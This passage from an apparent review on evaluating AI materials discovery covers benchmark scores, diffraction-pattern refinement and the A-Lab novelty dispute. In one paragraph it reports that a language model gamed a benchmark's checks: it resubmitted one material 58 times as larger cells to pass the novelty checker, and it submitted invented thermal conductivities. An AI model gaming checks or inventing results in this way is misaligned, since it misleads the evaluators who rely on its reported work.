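The choice of reference data can also change the result. *CrystalReasoner* (2026), which introduces a language model that writes crystal structures, measures novelty against the 24,231 Materials Project entries used to fine-tune the model. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database is many times larger, so a crystal known for decades can count as novel. The paper also sets the stability threshold at zero, so its SUN rate is not comparable with one that uses 100 meV per atom and a larger reference set. *Topology-Stratified Materials Discovery with A Flow-Based Generative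 Model* (2026) notes that the energy model and relaxation settings also affect the rate, and recommends reporting the stable, unique and novel rates separately where possible.

Some benchmarks now test a whole search instead of a batch of outputs. In *MADE* (2026), users build discovery agents from generative models, filters and planners, and compare how quickly different agents make progress. This is closer to how a laboratory would use AI, but the benchmark still uses a computed energy to determine what counts as a discovery.

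### Over 500 candidates and one plausible recipe

Material Discovery Bench adds two things to the stability screen: computed properties and a recipe. As the previous section described, its task is to find electrical insulators that carry heat out of stacked chips. A candidate has to meet all of these conditions in simulation:

- a thermal conductivity above 20 watts per metre-kelvin
- a dielectric constant below 10
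- a Young's modulus of at least 20 gigapascals and a shear modulus of at least 6, which measure resistance to stretching and to shearing
- dynamic stability

Discovered Materials, the start-up that runs the benchmark, tested seven language models in runs of 30 to 100 million tokens (the word fragments the models process). The models produced more than 500 candidates in total, and they also had to write a recipe for depositing each material as a thin film. Specialists in thin-film deposition wrote the grading criteria, a language model applied them, and the specialists checked its grades.

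| Model | Computed discoveries per run | Recipes with critical flaws | Recipes worth a try but unlikely to work | Plausible recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 65 | 14 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | 214 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.0 | not listed | not listed | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.8 | not listed | not listed | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 | 143 | 20 | 0 |
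| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.3 | not listed | not listed | 0 |

The first column of scores is an average per run and the others are totals, so dividing one by the other would be meaningless. Of the 510 recipes listed, one was plausible and 465 had flaws so serious that a reviewer would not attempt them. The most common reason was that the recipe offered no reasonable route to the intended phase.

The company also caught models gaming the computed checks. In an earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by describing it with larger and larger repeating cells. The novelty checker checked only whether the cell was new. StructureMatcher would have detected the duplicates, because it reduces every crystal to its smallest cell before comparing. In another run, the same model made 15 submissions in a row with invented thermal conductivities, although the instructions asked for measured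 values and warned that the grader would recompute them. Recomputing values is a good defence against invented ones, but it would not have revealed the duplicates.

According to EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (2026), a material counted as new if there was no record of anyone depositing it as a thin film under the specified manufacturing conditions. Chemists may already know some of the compositions.

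Discovered Materials builds AI agents for this kind of search, so it has an interest in showing that they are useful. That is a reason for caution about the 500 discoveries, but less so about the recipes, where the models did poorly. In Evertiq's *US startup Discovered Materials closes $9 million seed round* (2026), co-founder Akash Ramdas says the company has made new thermal materials that match established products. EconoTimes notes that the company has not identified these materials as candidates from the benchmark. As of 20 October 2026, the company had not reported successfully synthesizing the one candidate with a plausible recipe. That candidate has only passed another screen, and nobody has measured how often the recipe grader rejects a recipe that would work.

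### What a hull energy leaves out

A hull energy normally describes a perfect crystal at absolute zero, but furnaces run at a thousand degrees or more, and heat favours disorder. In Mg₃NiO₄, for example, if magnesium and nickel share their sites completely at random, the entropy of mixing lowers the free energy at 1,000 °C by about 31 meV per atom. The standard hull calculation omits this effect, which is as large as many of the energy differences that decide whether a compound passes.

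The score also contains no information about how to make the material. Schlesinger and colleagues compare two oxides with nearly the same hull energy, LaNb₃O₉ at 31 meV per atom and LaGaO₃ at 33. Chemists have made both by heating two simpler oxides together. But the starting powders for LaNb₃O₉ release much more energy by forming a different compound, LaNbO₄, and any LaNb₃O₉ that forms also tends to react with leftover powder.

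A measure called Γ puts numbers on this competition. In the version that Schlesinger and colleagues use, it is

Γ = 0.16 ΔG + 0.56 C₁ + 0.28 C₂

where ΔG is the energy change of the intended reaction, C₁ compares that reaction with the most favourable competing one, and C₂ measures the tendency of the product to react further. All are in meV per atom, and lower is better. Γ is 102 for LaNb₃O₉ and 40 for LaGaO₃. Temperature complicates the picture, since LaNb₃O₉ becomes more stable relative to its competitors when heated and LaGaO₃ becomes less so.

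Γ is calculated for a recipe and hull energy for a material. Neither accounts for how fast atoms diffuse or how new crystals start to grow, and both rely on a database that may lack an important competing phase.

### Judging synthesis predictors without recorded failures

Several groups have trained models to predict directly whether a material can be synthesized. Few failed attempts are recorded for these models to learn from, and a compound missing from the databases may be one nobody has tried to make. Developers therefore train on known materials as positive examples and treat the rest as unlabelled. They usually test such a model by its recall, the share of known materials that it classifies as synthesizable. Reported recall was 80–90% for the four models that Schlesinger and colleagues examined, but a model that classified every material as synthesizable would score 100%.

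To find false passes without any recorded failures, the team worked out the range of values that successful syntheses usually have. In 2,495 published reactions that made oxides of two metals, 92% had a Γ below 100 meV per atom. They set the same limit for the hull energy, based on the survey of known materials. They generated 2,673 hypothetical oxides, computed both quantities using CHGNet and ran the four predictors on them.

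| Test or predictor | Share of all 2,673 oxides that pass | Share that pass among the 679 more than 200 meV/atom above the hull |
|---|---|---|
| Hull energy below 100 meV/atom | 40% | 0% |
| Hull energy and best available Γ both below 100 | 16% | 0% |
| PU-CGNF | 77% | 56% |
| SynCoTrain | 72% | 66% |
| PU-CGCNN | 50% | 39% |
| SynthNN | 14% | close to 0% for the least stable |

The last column is the strongest evidence, because three of the four predictors passed between 39% and 66% of those 679 materials, even though making any of them would be exceptional. CHGNet's bias cannot explain this, because it makes materials look more stable than they are, so correcting it would make the predictors look worse.

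The 14% overstates the case for SynthNN, which passed only a quarter of the 136 oxides on the hull. Schlesinger and colleagues think it may be too pessimistic. The method is also limited because it scores predictors against a computed estimate, so a predictor that had learned something real about reaction speeds would lose marks wherever it disagreed with the thermodynamics. The team says that only attempted syntheses can settle how good these models are, and that for now the models are probably no more useful than the thermodynamic quantities themselves.

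### When a computed score is enough

A computed score is enough to support a claim about computation. For example, Matbench Discovery is a good test of whether a learned potential can replace DFT, because the DFT energy is by definition the right answer to that question.

A computed score is usually enough for discarding candidates too. A crystal 200 meV per atom above the hull might still be possible to make, but someone with thousands of alternatives loses little by skipping it. Ranking the remaining candidates by score is also reasonable if a later check will catch the unstable ones. In the pool where 1% of candidates were stable, a filter with 43% precision would save most of the DFT work, even though more than half of the candidates it passed would be unstable.

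A computed score cannot support a claim that someone has made a material or that a sample has the predicted structure. Mg₃NiO₄ passed a stability screen before it became an A-Lab target, but the resulting powder was disordered. A simulated thermal conductivity has the same limitation because it describes the simulated crystal, and a real film may contain defects or other phases.

The AI system with the most computed discoveries may not do best in the laboratory. On Material Discovery Bench, Claude Opus 5 came second on computed discoveries and Claude Fable 5 came sixth, but 96% of Opus 5's recipes had critical flaws, compared with 88% of Fable 5's. To find out which system would help a chemist make a material, an evaluator also has to grade the recipes and, eventually, the powders made from them.

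## Reading a diffraction pattern without an answer key

A newly made powder has no stored answer, so an analyst has to judge how well each possible set of phases fits the diffraction pattern and whether that set makes chemical sense. Software now does much of this analysis, often with a person checking it. *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026), a study of 240 syntheses, used a program to pick likely phases from four databases and fit them to the patterns. A diffraction specialist then checked every result, including by comparing it with alternative combinations of phases.

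The analyst inspects the raw pattern, lists the phases that could be present, searches databases for them and fits them. The analyst then examines what the fit leaves unexplained, tries other explanations and decides when to stop. Mistakes can enter at any step, and some of them make the fit look better.

### Before the fit

The raw pattern can reveal faults that a fit would hide, such as noise, which is worse in shorter scans. *Dara* reports that its program identified all the ingredients in 18 of 20 powder mixtures from two-minute scans and in all 20 from eight-minute scans. Cobalt adds noise when the X-rays come from copper, because cobalt atoms absorb those X-rays and emit their own. A broad hump under the peaks may come from glass, which has no repeating structure and so gives no sharp peaks.

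The height of the powder in its holder also affects the peak positions. If the surface sits a tenth of a millimetre too high in an instrument with a radius of 15 cm, a peak near 30° shifts to a higher angle by about 0.07°. In a sodium–potassium chloride, that shift would look like about two percentage points less potassium. A height error shifts all the peaks by similar amounts, whereas a change in cell size shifts the high-angle peaks more, so a scan over a wide range of angles can distinguish the two.

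The next step is to list every phase that the precursors could have formed. Leeman and colleagues give the example of a reaction between three elements, X, Y and Z, meant to produce XYZ. The list should include XY, XZ and YZ, other compounds of all three elements, the starting materials and any likely contaminants. If known materials can explain the pattern, there is no need to infer a new one. One target in *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* was Li₇La₃Zr₂O₁₂, which made up 91.4% of the sample by weight. The rest was La₂Zr₂O₇ and Li₂ZrO₃, each of which lacks one of the target's three metals.

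Contaminants are easier to overlook. One of the *Dara* mixtures contained nickel oxide, bismuth oxide and lithium carbonate, but its pattern also had peaks from about 3% of a bismuth oxide carbonate that nobody had added and that may have formed during mixing. Missing a phase usually leaves a peak unexplained, but not if the analysis includes a wrong phase with a peak in the same place.

The analyst then needs a reference structure for each candidate. Dara takes structures with the right elements from a database, removes duplicates and discards those known to be more than 100 meV per atom above the hull. It fails on disordered rock-salt oxides of lithium, manganese and titanium because the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database has no reference structure for them, even though battery researchers have studied them extensively. Sodium aluminium silicates cause the opposite problem, since the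 databases contain so many variants that several fit the pattern.

A reference structure can also have the right arrangement of atoms but be slightly the wrong size. The Materials Project lists copper with a cell edge of 3.577 Å, but Yadav and colleagues found 3.616 Å in one sample. With X-rays from a copper source, this 1% difference would move copper's strongest peak by half a degree. A fitting program that starts from the database value may miss the peak and estimate that the sample contains no copper.

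### Fitting the whole pattern

Rietveld refinement fits the pattern's entire profile, so the analyst does not have to separate overlapping peaks (Albinati and Willis, 2006, *The Rietveld method*). This is a great advantage for a compound like lead sulfate, whose pattern has 383 pairs of overlapping peaks (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *A self-learning scientific agent for X-ray diffraction*).

The program adjusts the model to minimise the weighted sum of squared differences between the two patterns:

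S = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − cᵢ)²

Here yᵢ and cᵢ are the measured and calculated intensities at the i-th angle. The weight wᵢ is 1/σᵢ², where σᵢ is the uncertainty of yᵢ. When a detector counts individual X-ray photons, the uncertainty of a count is roughly its square root, so the weight is 1/yᵢ. A difference of 20 therefore matters less on a count of 400 than on a count of 100.

The adjustable parameters describe the background, the instrument, the peak shape, the unit cell and the atoms. Analysts usually let the program adjust the background and the amount of each phase first, then add the unit cell and the peak shape, and add the atoms last. If the program adjusts everything at once, it may stop at a bad combination of values because every small change makes the fit worse.

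In *The Loss Landscape of Powder X-Ray Diffraction-Based Structure Optimization Is Too Rough*, Segal, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with ten known crystals. They distorted each crystal slightly, then tried to recover it through small changes that brought its calculated pattern closer to that of the original. The search often stopped at a wrong structure. For U₂Ti, they found several wrong pairs of cell lengths where the search could get stuck, all with patterns very similar to the correct one. Forcing the cell to keep the right type of symmetry helped a lot, but they took that symmetry from the known answer. An analyst can repeat the fit from different starting points to see whether the result changes.

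The fit also gives the amount of each phase. Every phase has a scale factor that multiplies its calculated pattern, and the program converts the scale factors into weight fractions. The usual calculation assumes that the sample is fully crystalline, so if half of it is glass, the crystalline phases still add up to 100%. Other modelling choices can change the fractions considerably. Yadav and colleagues analysed a sample of LK-99, a compound once claimed to be a room-temperature superconductor, and found 56% LK-99 and 19% copper sulfide. In the published analysis, the same two phases made up 41% and 35%. Only the first result would meet the A-Lab's rule that the target should exceed half of the product.

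### The residual in a three-point example

The weighted-profile residual divides the minimised sum by the weighted size of the pattern:

Rwp = 100% × √[Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − cᵢ)² / Σ wᵢyᵢ²]

Suppose a pattern has only three points:

| Measured count | Calculated count | Difference | Weight | Weight × difference² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 1/100 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 420 | −20 | 1/400 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 1/100 | 0.25 |

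The last column adds up to 2.25. Because the weights are 1/yᵢ, the denominator is the total count, 600. Rwp is the square root of 2.25/600, or 6.1%.

Adding 1,000 background counts to every measured and calculated point leaves the differences at 10, −20 and 5, but makes the weights smaller and raises the total count to 3,600. The weighted sum falls to 0.40 and Rwp to 1.05%, even though the model describes the peaks no better than before.

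Two related quantities take account of the noise:

Rexp = 100% × √[N / Σ wᵢyᵢ²]

GoF = Rwp / Rexp

N is the number of points (strictly, minus the number of adjusted parameters). The expected residual, Rexp, is the residual that a perfect model would have on average, differing from the data only by noise. The goodness of fit, GoF, is therefore about 1 for a perfect model. Many papers report its square, called χ².

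GoF has problems of its own. Suppose the analyst counts for a hundred times as long, without background, and the model is still wrong by the same percentages:

| Case | Rwp | Rexp | GoF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original counts | 6.1% | 7.1% | 0.87 |
| 1,000 background counts added to each point | 1.05% | 2.9% | 0.36 |
| No background, counts 100 times larger | 6.1% | 0.71% | 8.7 |

The longer measurement makes the same model look ten times worse by GoF, because there is less noise to obscure its errors. With only three points, a GoF below 1 can easily happen by chance. In a real pattern with thousands of points, it means someone has overestimated the uncertainties or given the model enough freedom to fit the noise.

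Toby (2006), in *R factors in Rietveld analysis*, showed that a large background can lower Rwp without improving the fit. In two simulated patterns with the same peaks, counting time and misfit, Rwp was 23% without background and 3.5% with a large one. Toby had not seen any index that could serve as an absolute measure of quality, and thought it more important to look at the plotted fit and check that the model is chemically plausible.

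An Rwp cut-off can fail badly on real samples. Cao and colleagues fitted an ancient Egyptian cosmetic with the five phases that earlier studies had identified in it, and got an Rwp of 13.1%. For another sample, *Dara* gives four conflicting explanations with Rwp values between 2.20% and 2.33%. A 10% cut-off would reject the five-phase fit to the cosmetic, which has independent support, and accept all four conflicting explanations of the other sample.

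Rwp is still useful for comparing models of the same data. Toby recommends comparing a Rietveld fit with a Le Bail or Pawley fit, which keeps the unit cell but fits each peak's height directly to the data, without a model of the atoms. If the Rietveld fit is equally good, the remaining misfit comes from something like peak shape or background, and moving the atoms will not help. If the Rietveld fit is much worse, the model of the crystal has a problem.

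### What the fit leaves unexplained

Analysts plot the difference between the measured and calculated patterns below the fit. Its shape often points to a cause:

| Feature of the difference curve | Possible cause | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| A dip next to a bump at many peaks | Wrong cell size or sample height | See how the shift changes with angle |
| A measured peak that the model lacks | Another phase, or lower symmetry than the model assumes | Look for the other peaks that each explanation predicts |
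| A calculated peak that the measurement lacks | Wrong phase, or atomic ordering that the sample does not have | Fit a disordered version |
| Peaks in the right places with the wrong heights | Preferred orientation, or wrong atoms | Repack the powder and measure again |
| A broad hump | Glass, or a poor background model | Add a known amount of a crystalline standard |

The second row is often the hardest to resolve. Teaching slides by Toby list both explanations for a peak the model does not account for. A second phase normally gives several peaks, so the analyst can look for the others, but a minor phase may have only one peak strong enough to see.

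The platform described in *MatDiffract* (2026), which was tested on 875 measured patterns, checks the difference curve and the peak positions as well as Rwp. Language models do not always make these extra checks. In *AutoXRD*, Wu and Sun (2027) gave ten models a fit that had a lower Rwp than the previous one but left a new peak unexplained, and nine of them accepted it.

### Why several explanations can fit

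The sample with four explanations came from a furnace reaction involving lithium, sodium, aluminium, silicon, cobalt and oxygen. All four explanations share two main phases, a sodium aluminium silicate and a solid solution between LiCoO₂ and LiAlO₂. The third phase could be silica, a cobalt oxide or silicate, Al₂CoO₄ or NaCo₃O₄. Each of these candidates has a strong peak near 36.5° that matches one in the measurement, and most of its other peaks overlap with those of the main phases. The four explanations differ in Rwp by at most 0.13 percentage points, which is too little to justify choosing between silica and a cobalt compound.

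A pattern can also be ambiguous because two elements scatter X-rays almost equally. Manganese has only one more electron than chromium, so peak heights barely depend on which of the two is present. When *Dara* analysed the product of a reaction between their oxides, two compounds with the same structure but different proportions of the metals both fitted the pattern well. The peak positions gave the sample a cell edge of 8.454 Å, between the compounds' 8.435 Å and 8.479 Å. This suggests an intermediate composition, possibly with equal amounts of manganese and chromium, as in the starting powders.

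Light atoms are hard to locate because they have few electrons. Lithium has 3 and lead has 82, so moving a lithium atom in a lead compound hardly changes the pattern. *Powder Diffraction Crystal Structure Determination Using Generative Models* (2024) reports that refinement brought most AI-predicted structures closer to the correct ones, with larger gains for those without light elements. Fewer than 5% of the structures became less accurate. A refinement program uses only the diffraction data, so it can move atoms to unreasonable positions if that improves the fit.

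Preferred orientation means that the grains do not point equally in all directions, which changes the heights of the peaks. Plate-shaped crystals, for example, tend to lie flat in the holder. This strengthens the peaks from layers parallel to the plates and weakens others, sometimes until they vanish. A program can correct for this, but the same correction can also compensate for wrong atomic positions in the proposed structure.

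Symmetry causes a more basic ambiguity. Crystals have 230 possible sets of symmetry rules, called space groups. Some rules make the waves from certain layers cancel exactly, and crystallographers use the missing peaks as clues. But different space groups can have the same missing peaks. In *Attention Is Not All You Need for Diffraction*, Ratcliff sorts the 230 into 99 groups that he says powder diffraction can distinguish. One group contains five cubic space groups, none of which forces any peak to vanish. Peak heights may still favour one of the five when the analyst fits a full atomic model, but overlap and preferred orientation weaken that evidence.

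Finally, two parameters can have nearly the same effect on the pattern. If a tenth of the atoms on a site are missing, that site scatters 10% less at every angle. Atomic vibration also weakens scattering, by the factor exp(−B sin²θ/λ²), where B measures how much the atoms move. With copper X-rays, a B of 1.2 Å² reduces the scattering by 3% at 2θ = 30°, 10% at 55° and 22% at 90°. A long, clean scan can separate the two effects, but on a short, noisy one the program can substitute one for the other with little change in Rwp. Sample height and cell size can be confused in a similar way.

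### Better fits from worse models

Some of these mistakes come from giving the model more freedom. In the three-point example, suppose someone adds an invented phase whose only peak contributes 10 counts at the first point. The calculated value there becomes exactly 100, and Rwp falls from 6.1% to 4.6%. But noise alone typically changes a count of 100 by about 10, so the original 10-count difference didn't need a new phase to explain it.

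Adding a phase can never make the best possible fit worse, because the program can set that phase's amount to zero and recover the old fit. Simple crystals are especially easy to add by mistake. *Dara* notes that the program sometimes proposes lithium or sodium metal, which would react quickly in air. These metals have only a few strong peaks, which easily coincide with other peaks in a crowded pattern.

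Lower symmetry also gives a model more adjustable parameters. A cubic cell has one adjustable edge length, while an orthorhombic cell has three and can reproduce the cubic cell by making them equal. The atoms also have more freedom to move. Leeman and colleagues therefore recommend the more symmetrical model when two fit about equally well, and they found that automated refinement had changed the symmetry of some A-Lab targets. Following this recommendation helps researchers avoid claiming an ordered structure without enough evidence, but they can still miss real ordering if its weak peaks are lost in the noise.

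The analyst needs a rule for when to stop adding phases. By default, Dara stops when the improvement in a background-corrected residual falls below 2%, and it allows at most five phases because peaks overlap too severely beyond that. A fixed threshold can miss a real trace phase or accept one that only compensates for a badly modelled peak. A person should also check that every clear peak has an explanation and that the remaining misfit has an understood cause. If several explanations remain plausible, the analyst should report all of them.

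### How automated tools search and check

*Dara* describes a program that produces such a list. It starts with single phases and adds others one at a time, building a tree of combinations. Fitting every combination would take too long, so it first compares peaks using a quick score:

Score = (matched + wrong height − 0.1 × missing − 0.5 × extra) / total measured intensity

Each term is a sum of peak intensities. Missing peaks, which are in the measurement but not in the candidate's pattern, carry a small penalty because another phase may produce them. Extra peaks, which are in the candidate's pattern but not in the measurement, carry five times that penalty because they suggest that the structure is wrong, as the absent 21.1° peak did for ordered Mg₃NiO₄. Peaks with the wrong height get full credit, to allow for preferred orientation.

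Dara sends the most promising combinations to a Rietveld program. It groups phases whose patterns are nearly identical, continues the search with one from each group and reports the rest as alternatives. In a test on 20 products of furnace reactions, Dara's top answer accounted for every peak in 15 patterns, compared with 16 for a human expert and 7 for the commercial program Jade. The expert had seen Dara's suggestions, so the expert's score was not independent of Dara's. The test measured whether each peak had an explanation, which is easier than getting every phase right.

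One of Dara's failures shows how the quick score can mislead. A product contained YFeO₃ and Y₂O₃, which both have a peak near 20°. Dara found the YFeO₃, whose peak there is small, but treated the measured peak as explained. It then chose the wrong crystal form of Y₂O₃, one without a peak at that angle, so the final fit left most of the measured peak unmatched.

Yadav and colleagues' program, RADAR-PD, narrows the search differently. It divides the pattern into 64 broad bins, and a small neural network ranks the candidates by how well they match it. Broad bins make the ranking less sensitive to small errors in cell size. The program then changes each leading candidate's cell by up to 3% to line up the peaks, which would correct the copper reference that was 1% too small. Finally, it runs a Rietveld fit, subtracts the phases it has found and searches for others in what remains.

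On 291 mineral patterns from the RRUFF database, RADAR-PD found the reference phase in 79.7% and Dara in 64.3%. A result counted as a success if any returned phase matched the reference, so extra wrong phases were not penalized. The language model GPT-4 chose the reference labels and judged the matches. The team kept only labels that gave a good enough Rietveld fit, which left 291 of 1,430 patterns, so the test was probably easier than the full collection.

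In other tests, RADAR-PD did report phases that were not in the sample. Yadav and colleagues gave it neutron data from a mixture of four oxides and told it that one was CeO₂. It identified all four but also reported 1–2% of a fifth phase that was not in the mixture. When they told it only which elements were present, it missed the zinc oxide, which made up 7.4% of the sample, and reported 2.3% ZnCrO₄ instead.

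AutoXRD takes a different approach by controlling which changes to a fit an AI system may keep. A language model proposes each change and predicts its effect, for example that correcting the sample's zero angle will reduce a steady offset in the peaks. Fixed rules, which do not depend on the language model's judgement, then check the result. Some combinations are forbidden from the start: the system may not adjust site occupancy together with atomic vibration, or the zero angle together with the cell size. Wu and Sun accept a change only if it meets all of these conditions:

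- the predicted effect occurs and is at least as large as predicted
- the fit has no new physical violations, such as impossible occupancies
- Rwp rises by no more than 2% of its previous value
- the share of unexplained peaks rises by no more than 0.02
- no two parameters have a correlation above 0.98, where the program reports correlations
- an overall score improves

The overall score subtracts penalties for misfit, unexplained peaks, extra parameters and other faults. GoF has a weight of 1, the share of unexplained peaks a weight of 3 and each parameter a weight of 0.002. Suppose a change lowers GoF from 1.50 to 1.46 but adds two parameters and raises the share of unexplained peaks by 0.02. The score gains 0.04 from the better fit and loses 0.064, so the system rejects the change.

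Wu and Sun tested these checks on ten questions about whether to accept a fit. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 90.0 with the checks and 72.5 without them. The sample is small, and the questions tested whether the model could apply validation criteria, not how often it would identify the phases in a new powder. The accompanying benchmark, XRD-Bench, also includes complete analyses of measured patterns.

A newer system, Gan Jiang, has the best identification results. Cao and colleagues built it so that agreement between two search methods cannot override a failed check against the measured peaks. If no single phase passes, it can run XDecomposer, a program for separating mixtures. Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026) explain in *XDecomposer* that most methods that infer structures directly from patterns assume a single phase and fail when there are several.

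| Program | Test | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dara | 20 known mixtures, 8-minute scans | Every phase found and none added | 100% |
| Dara | 20 furnace products | Every peak explained | 75% |
| Dara | 291 mineral patterns | Reference phase among the answers | 64.3% |
| RADAR-PD | 291 mineral patterns | Reference phase among the answers | 79.7% |
| Gan Jiang | Simulated single-phase patterns | First answer correct | 96.3% |
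| Gan Jiang | Single-phase minerals from RRUFF | First answer correct | 81.8% |
| Gan Jiang | Single-phase patterns from opXRD, a collection of laboratory data | First answer correct | 40.8% |

The measures differ, so programs can be compared only on the same test. The three Gan Jiang results use the same measure, and in each the system was not told which elements were present. Gan Jiang's accuracy falls by more than half from simulated patterns to opXRD, and the strongest competing method's accuracy falls from 58.0% to 26.5%. A score on simulated patterns is therefore a poor estimate of how well a program would grade real powders.

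### Measurements that settle the remaining questions

When several explanations survive, the best further measurement is one for which they predict different results.

| Remaining question | Measurement | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Which elements are in a minor phase? | Elemental analysis in a scanning electron microscope | It can analyse individual grains if they are large enough |
| How do two elements with similar electron counts share the sites? | Neutron diffraction | Neutrons scatter from nuclei, so neighbouring elements can differ strongly |
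| Where are the light atoms? | Neutron diffraction | Light nuclei can scatter as strongly as heavy ones |
| Which symmetry does a crystal have, or which peaks overlap? | Electron diffraction in a transmission electron microscope | A single grain gives spots in separate directions, which a powder merges into one line |

For the sample with four explanations, *Dara* indicates that elemental analysis may be necessary. A grain containing silicon and oxygen but no sodium, aluminium or cobalt would support silica, while one containing sodium and cobalt but no aluminium or silicon would support NaCo₃O₄. Al₂CoO₄ would be harder to confirm, because the solid solution between LiCoO₂ and LiAlO₂ also contains aluminium and cobalt, and most instruments used for this analysis cannot detect lithium. The grains must be larger than the region the electron beam excites, typically about a micrometre, or the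 result will combine signals from neighbouring phases.

Neutron diffraction would distinguish manganese from chromium very well. A nucleus's scattering length, which measures how strongly it scatters neutrons, is −3.7 femtometres for manganese and +3.6 for chromium. Because the signs are opposite, the waves from the two elements partly cancel, so swapping their positions changes the pattern a great deal. Tin and antimony, which made the A-Lab's Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ so hard to judge, have closer scattering lengths of 6.2 and 5.6. The relative difference is small, though larger than the difference in their electron counts. X-rays tuned close to an energy that one of the two elements absorbs strongly would be another way to separate them.

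Electron diffraction can reveal weak diffraction spots from atomic ordering that would disappear into the background of a powder pattern. It examines only a few grains, though, so the analyst still needs the powder pattern to check that those grains represent the sample. Neutron diffraction measures more powder but requires a reactor or an accelerator. A laboratory that makes 20 samples a day cannot send them all to such a facility, so it has to choose those where the result could change the verdict.

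## Deciding whether a new material was made: the A-Lab and MatterGen disputes

Leeman and colleagues propose a two-part test for any claim that a phase which could explain a diffraction pattern is a new material. The claimant must first say what the material is new compared with, then show that known materials explain the data less well.

The second requirement is stricter than it sounds. The obvious way to check a prediction is to calculate the predicted crystal's pattern and see whether it fits the measurement. Leeman and colleagues call this a positive testing strategy, because it looks only for confirmation, and they consider it inadequate in a field where chemists have already made so many compounds. A good fit favours the new material only if the known candidates fit worse. In terms of odds:

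odds after the measurement = odds before × P(pattern if the material is new) / P(pattern if it is a known one)

For Mg₃NiO₄, the missing peak at 21.1° makes the top of the fraction almost zero. For Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, the predicted compound and the known disordered one would give nearly the same pattern, so the fraction is close to 1 and even a perfect fit barely changes the odds. The starting odds usually favour the known material, since someone has already shown that it can form.

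### How the A-Lab arrived at 41 successes

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) first presented the A-Lab's results. The headline result was 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71% (Chemistry World, 2024).

To choose targets, the team started from Materials Project entries with no counterpart in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD). They kept compounds of three or more elements that were no more than 10 meV per atom above the hull, and left out radioactive, toxic and very rare elements. They also removed every composition that appeared in a handbook of inorganic substances or in a set of recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 publications. This left 432 candidates, of which 146 were predicted by calculations to be stable in air. The team took its targets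 from those whose starting powders it could easily get.

Because every Materials Project entry is ordered, these filters could miss known disordered compounds. For example, one target was MgTi₂NiO₆, but the ICSD already had a disordered crystal with the same proportions of elements, under the formula Ni₀.₅Mg₀.₅TiO₃.

After the robots made a sample, software interpreted its diffraction pattern. For each target, the team trained a neural network on 200 simulated patterns for every reference phase that could contain the target's elements. The target's own patterns had to be simulated from its computed structure. DFT tends to overestimate the size of unit cells. Across 11,519 known structures, Szymanski and colleagues found that computed volumes were 4.3% too large on average, enough to shift a peak near 30° by about 0.4°. A machine-learned correction reduced the average volume error to 1.8%,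 which shifts the same peak by about 0.2°.

A second program then carried out the Rietveld refinement. The team had trained it by reinforcement learning on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, Li₂MnO₃, and rewarded it for lowering Rwp in few steps. The reward did not depend on whether the list of phases was right. This matters because, as Leeman and colleagues explain, a small impurity peak may be irrelevant to the research question, while the absence of an equally small peak can rule out the predicted structure. The two can change a fit statistic by the same amount.

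If the automated fit was poor, people refined the pattern by hand. Where they suspected disorder, they tried a version of the target in which similar metals shared sites. They counted this disordered version as a success if it kept the target's crystal structure and overall composition.

### Four kinds of error

Leeman and colleagues checked the 36 compounds that the original paper classed as full successes, including two that needed human help. They found at least one of four types of error in 35 of them.

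| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to support any conclusion | 18 | KBaPrWO₆, where the model leaves clear peaks unexplained |
| The fitted structure is not the predicted one | 8 | NaCaMgFe(SiO₃)₄, predicted as ordered but fitted with disordered metals |
| There is no evidence of the predicted ordering, and a known disordered version exists | 24 | MgTi₂NiO₆ |
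| The compound was already in the literature | 3 | MgTi₄(PO₄)₆, which chemists reported in 1993 |

The counts add up to more than 36 because many compounds have more than one error. The third error affects two thirds of the successes. For example, five of the A-Lab's compounds are ordered versions of disordered lead antimony oxides that chemists described in the 1980s.

The A-Lab's analysis of Ba₂ZrSnO₆ contains the first three errors. In the predicted crystal, zirconium and tin alternate on separate sites, which doubles the cell edge. The structure file that the A-Lab team published had the two metals sharing sites, so the file no longer described the predicted crystal, and the fit still left many significant peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues got a much better fit with four known phases: 44% BaSnO₃ by weight, 21% disordered BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃, and the starting materials SnO₂ and ZrO₂.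 The disordered phase has the same overall composition as the target. Even if it counts as the target, 21% is far below the 50% at which the A-Lab stopped looking for better recipes.

This alternative also fails to account for all the barium. The target has one barium atom for each atom of tin or zirconium, but by these weights the four phases together have fewer than one for every two. The missing barium could be in glass or an unidentified phase, or the weights could be wrong. Leeman and colleagues worked from digitised images of the published plots and do not present their fits as definitive. Their fit is good evidence against the A-Lab's reading of the pattern, but weaker evidence of exactly what the crucible contained.

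In some cases the A-Lab's data could not have shown whether a compound's metal atoms were ordered. Ordering of magnesium and copper in MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ would produce a new peak at 9.3°, but the lab's scans started at 10°. In MgTi₂NiO₆, ordering changes only the peak heights, and only slightly, so the team would have needed very careful intensity measurements and an explicit comparison of the ordered and disordered models.

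Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had made three compounds as predicted, or 5% of its targets, and that all three were already known. One of them, CaFe₂P₂O₉, is also the A-Lab's best case. The first recipes gave glassy samples at 1,100 °C. At 800 °C they gave two phosphates that would release only 8 meV per atom by reacting to form the target. The A-Lab's planning algorithm switched to precursors that reacted through a different intermediate, which left 77 meV per atom to release, and the yield reached 75%. Mineralogists described the same compound as a new natural mineral in 2023, in a paper that came out after the A-Lab team had submitted its own, so whether CaFe₂P₂O₉ was new depends on which date is used.

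### The team's replies

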